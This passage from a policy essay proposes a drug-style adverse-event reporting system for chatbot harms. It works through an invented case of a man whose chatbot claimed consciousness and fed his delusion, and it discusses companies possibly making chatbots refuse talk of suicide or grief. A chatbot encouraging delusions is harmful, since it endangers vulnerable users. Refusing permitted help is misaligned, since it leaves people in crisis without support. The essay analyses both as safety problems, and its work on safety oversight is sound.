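Chatbots also have no equivalent of a medicine's label, which separates expected events from unexpected ones. A regulator could treat every serious event as unexpected at first, which is simple but would produce more urgent reports. Alternatively, it could make companies publish a list of known harms, which worried relatives could also read.

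A 15-day deadline seems feasible for chatbots but rather slow, because an update can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Gailmard and colleagues point out that American developers of automated driving systems have had to report crashes within one day. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest that companies send a short notice soon after discovering a severe incident and add details later. This two-step approach would suit deaths and sudden clusters of cases.

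Deciding when the deadline should start is harder. Chatbot companies store their users' private conversations, which drug companies don't normally have. If the deadline ran from when a company stored an alarming message, the company would nearly always be late, but if it ran only from when an employee read the message, the company would have a reason not to read any. A reasonable compromise would be to start it when a user report arrives or a reviewer confirms a flag, and to require regular searches for unreported cases.

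Signal detection should be easier, because the company has exact usage data and can calculate a rate instead of comparing shares of reports.

The rate still needs careful interpretation because chatbots have no fixed dose. Nine hours of help with a spreadsheet is a different exposure from nine hours of talk about cosmic secrets. Vulnerable people also seek the product out, often when they are already getting worse. Drug researchers face a similar problem with antidepressants, since people who take them attempt suicide more often than other people, partly because they were depressed to begin with. But doctors record why they prescribe an antidepressant, and nobody records why a person starts talking to a chatbot.

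Finally, someone has to be able to act on a signal. A chatbot company can replace a faulty model in about a day, much faster than a drug company could collect tablets from pharmacies and homes, but it may not do so voluntarily. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that no companion chatbot company can safely act alone, because it would lose users to competitors with more engaging products. She describes the proposed bans on companion chatbots for children as effectively recalls, and thinks a power to order recalls would hold every company to the same minimum standard. That seems right, although a sudden recall can itself hurt people, as Replika's users found in 2023. A regulator would therefore also need the power to order a gradual withdrawal.

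### An invented case, from report to decision

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot company on May 4. Her brother had used its chatbot for a year to draft work emails. In early April he began talking to it for most of the night, and after three weeks he was convinced that it was conscious and had chosen him to set it free. He is now in a psychiatric hospital. She has seen a few screenshots and knows his email address.

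A user can fill in only some of the fields a useful report would need. The company or the hospital would have to add the others.

| Field | What it contains in this case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The sister, and how to contact her | Sister |
| Person affected | A code instead of a name; male, 31 | Sister |
| Event | Believes the chatbot is conscious and has chosen him; barely sleeps | Sister and hospital |
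| Outcome | Admitted to hospital on April 27 | Hospital |
| Product | App, model version on each day, settings, and whether memory was on | Company |
| Amount of use | About 20 minutes a day for a year, then nine hours a day from April 6 | Company |
| Transcript | Preserved in full; belief first appears on April 14 | Company |
| Health and other causes | No earlier psychosis; smokes cannabis at weekends; slept about three hours a night | Hospital |
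| Company's response | Date received, who read it, what they did | Company |

The company should preserve the conversations immediately, before anyone deletes them or the company retires the model. Whether to read them is a separate decision, because the brother hasn't agreed and may be too ill to. The hospital can help by asking about his chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* recommends that psychiatrists take a "technological history", much as they ask about alcohol and drugs. They would ask which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and at what time of night, whether he has named the chatbot, whether it has influenced important decisions, and how he reacts when he stops using it.

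By May 19, the company has to send the regulator the information it has. In June it adds that the brother stopped using the chatbot in hospital, took antipsychotic medication, and no longer holds the belief.

A reviewer can now ask whether the chatbot was responsible. A common method for drugs is the Naranjo scale, which adds up points from ten questions. A total of 9 or more means a "definite" reaction, 5–8 "probable", 1–4 "possible" and 0 "doubtful", according to the version in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*. The table applies the scale to the brother's case as if the chatbot were a drug.

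| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established that the product can do this? | No | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the exposure? | Yes | +2 |
| Did the person improve after stopping? | Yes | +1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes, cannabis or lack of sleep | −1 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | Yes, a psychiatrist's examination | +1 |
| Five others, on restarting, placebos, blood levels, dose and earlier reactions | Not tested, unclear or not applicable | 0 |
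| Total | "Possible" | 3 |

Without the cannabis and the lost sleep, the fourth answer would add two points instead of subtracting one, and the total would be 6, or "probable". One judgement can change the score for a medicine just as much. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* describes a patient who became psychotic on a drug already known to cause psychosis. That case scored only 4, but would have scored 7 if the assessors could have ruled out the patient's other medicines as the cause.

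The scale probably overstates the case against the chatbot in two places. The brother stopped using the chatbot, started medication and began sleeping again in the same week, so his recovery doesn't show which change helped. His heavy use may also have been an early symptom rather than an exposure. The first question will get the same answer for every patient for some time, because the review *Characterizing the spiral* found that no reported case had established that AI use caused a delusion.

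Unlike a tablet, a chatbot leaves a transcript, which investigators can also use to check who first suggested that it was conscious, what it replied when the man doubted this or mentioned his sister's worries, and whether it ever suggested that he sleep. They can rerun the conversation on the same model version and on an older one to see whether both encourage the belief. This is the nearest equivalent to restarting a drug, and it puts no patient at risk. It can show that a version tends to write dangerous replies, but not that those replies made this man ill.

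The reviewer might also record what part the chatbot seems to have played. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, uses four categories. A chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off new symptoms in a healthy person, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a coauthor that develops a harmful story with the user, or merely the object of a delusion. The brother's chatbot looks like a catalyst or a coauthor. When the chatbot is merely the object, the delusion might have been about something else if chatbots didn't exist, so changing the model would be less likely to help.

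One "possible" case would not justify changing a product that millions of people use. But suppose the company released a new version on April 1 and then sorted all its serious reports of new delusions by the version in use when the belief began:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 50 million | 50 million |
| Weeks in use | 10 | 4 |
| Serious reports of new delusions | 20 | 24 |
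| Reports per 100 million users per week | 4 | 12 |

At the old rate, four weeks would have produced eight reports instead of 24. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so this is a signal, but it could have an innocent explanation. If a newspaper ran a story about chatbot delusions in April, the reviewers could check how many of the 24 families wrote in after it appeared. Comparing reports of other harms would not settle the matter, because those would probably not have risen as much. The reviewers should also look at hours of use. If the new version kept people talking for longer, the rate per hour might be unchanged, though that would not be very reassuring.

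Next the reviewers read the 24 cases and find that the chatbot claimed to be conscious in 17 of them. When they rerun those conversations, the new version makes the claim in 45% of attempts and the old one in 10%. This is enough evidence for the company to act, even without proof that the brother would otherwise have stayed well. It moves long conversations back to the old version, tells the regulator and the public why, and searches its stored conversations for people in the same state whose families never wrote. If the rate then falls back to about four, the evidence against the new version will be considerably stronger.

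### Objections to a reporting system

A popular chatbot could generate an enormous number of complaints, many of them trivial or false. Dai and colleagues worry that people will try to manipulate the system, as crowds do when they post hostile reviews of a film or a restaurant. The size of the problem depends mostly on the threshold for reporting. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users sent in a complaint each week, there would be about 5 million a year, nearly as many reports as the FDA receives. If the system accepted only reports of serious outcomes, and one user in a million sent one each week, there would be about 52,000 a year, which is manageable. This is a good argument for starting narrowly, as the California report recommends.

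Too few reports may be the bigger problem. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, held focus groups and interviews with 200 people in Britain on behalf of the medicines regulator. Most users said they wouldn't report harm from a mental-health app, because they wouldn't know how, expected it to make no difference, or would find it too hard while they were unwell. Few had heard of the Yellow Card scheme. Sending a Yellow Card report also brings no treatment or compensation, so people who may be struggling would have to do it for the benefit of others. Participants preferred a single channel for good and bad feedback, and suggested that the app could check in with users from time to time and pass on strongly negative answers.

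Privacy is a more serious objection, but a regulator rarely needs the whole transcript. The company could send a short summary and keep the conversation in case an inspector has to read it. The company should accept information from relatives without giving them any in return, because an abusive former partner could pose as a worried relative to find out what someone had told a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* compares secure conversation logs to an aircraft's flight recorder but warns about confidentiality. The comparison has limits, because pilots know about the recorder and are at work.

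Companies might also respond to a reporting duty by making their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide, grief or anything else that could lead to a report. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, asks what would happen if the chatbots were turned off. A fifth of British adults report a common mental-health concern, and demand for services has risen by 21% since 2016, so many of the people a chatbot turned away would have to wait for help or go without. The medicines model partly answers this objection, because American drug companies must report a drug's failure to work as an adverse event, and a chatbot system could likewise accept reports from people whom a chatbot refused to help in a crisis. But someone who gets a refusal is more likely to close the app than to file a report. Regulators would have to test for excessive refusals themselves, and even that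 would not fully answer the objection.

The cost to small companies is easier to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company pays for reporting only when an adverse event occurs. This is a little optimistic, because someone has to read the complaints to find the ones that qualify. A free standard form would help, as would requiring the model's supplier to do the technical analysis. Exempting companies with few employees would be a mistake, since a small team can run an app with millions of users. It would make more sense to apply the full duties to companies with many users and require every company to report a death.

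Lawyers will object that a report could be used against the company that filed it. The medicines rules state that a report is not an admission, and some systems go further. According to the survey by Gailmard and colleagues, health professionals who report voluntarily to the American drug database are protected from civil liability, and the vaccine database extends this protection to manufacturers. For chatbots, it would be reasonable to keep the report itself out of court while leaving the transcript available as evidence to the injured user or their family. Companies could then report promptly without the report being used against them.

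### The aviation alternative

Aviation offers a different model, based on confidentiality. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, can't use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim describe it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

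The main strength of the medicines model is that it collects reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so reports of them can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. For example, a chatbot might give a user the wrong dose of a medicine, which the user happens to check with a pharmacist before taking it.

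The companies' own staff are probably best placed to report problems confidentially. OpenAI employees thought the April 2025 update was off before its release, and the company's support staff had read Allan Brooks's emails. An outside body that took confidential reports might have heard about both problems that spring.

Still, the model did poorly when American railways copied it, again with NASA in charge. Only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would do better, because these companies compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

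Users also differ from pilots, who know what a near miss looks like and are protected from punishment if they report one. Users have done nothing wrong, so immunity gives them no reason to report, and someone who is becoming delusional doesn't experience the conversation as a near miss. A confidential channel would therefore be valuable for employees and perhaps clinicians, but a poor substitute for requiring companies to report.

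### Who should report, to whom, and who investigates?

Most of the proposals combine compulsory and voluntary reports, including CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which would send the reports to an independent outside body. The proposals differ mostly on exceptions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This seems unwise for chatbots, because OpenAI's April 2025 update had done well in the company's tests.

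Companies also tend to exploit gaps in vague rules. Wei and Heim describe American states that required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted. Some companies did not report the theft even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. A chatbot rule that covered only harm "caused by" the product would encourage the same behaviour, since a company could nearly always say the cause was uncertain.

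Users will mostly send reports to the company, whatever the rules say. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. The company also has the usage data and can fix the fault. But Dai and colleagues warn that a company running its own reporting system can ignore the results or not publish them, while an outside organisation lacks the data and may run out of money.

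Under a compromise used for American banks, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints from the public in a database and forwards them to the banks, which have to respond. Dai and colleagues criticise the bureau for concentrating on settling individual complaints, although academics who analysed them together found worrying trends. A chatbot regulator could forward complaints in the same way and also analyse them together. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* further argues for a shared public clearing house because a flaw in one AI system often exists in others built in a similar way. Users of a rival chatbot would therefore want to know about the invented company's April problem.

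The hardest decision is who should investigate. Wei and Heim observe that few systems both learn from incidents and punish those responsible, because people report less freely to someone who can fine them. The United States avoids this problem in transport by having accidents investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not regulate the industry. A similar board for AI could examine the worst chatbot cases, and a regulator with the power to order changes could receive the routine reports.

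Drug regulators have the most relevant experience, but their existing systems may not be ready. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's reports on about 950 devices that use AI and found the system insufficient for judging whether they were safe and effective. Investigators will need staff who understand both psychosis and language models, and the legal right to obtain transcripts. They will also need access to old models, which companies regularly retire, because being able to run the version a patient talked to is one of the few advantages chatbots have over drugs.
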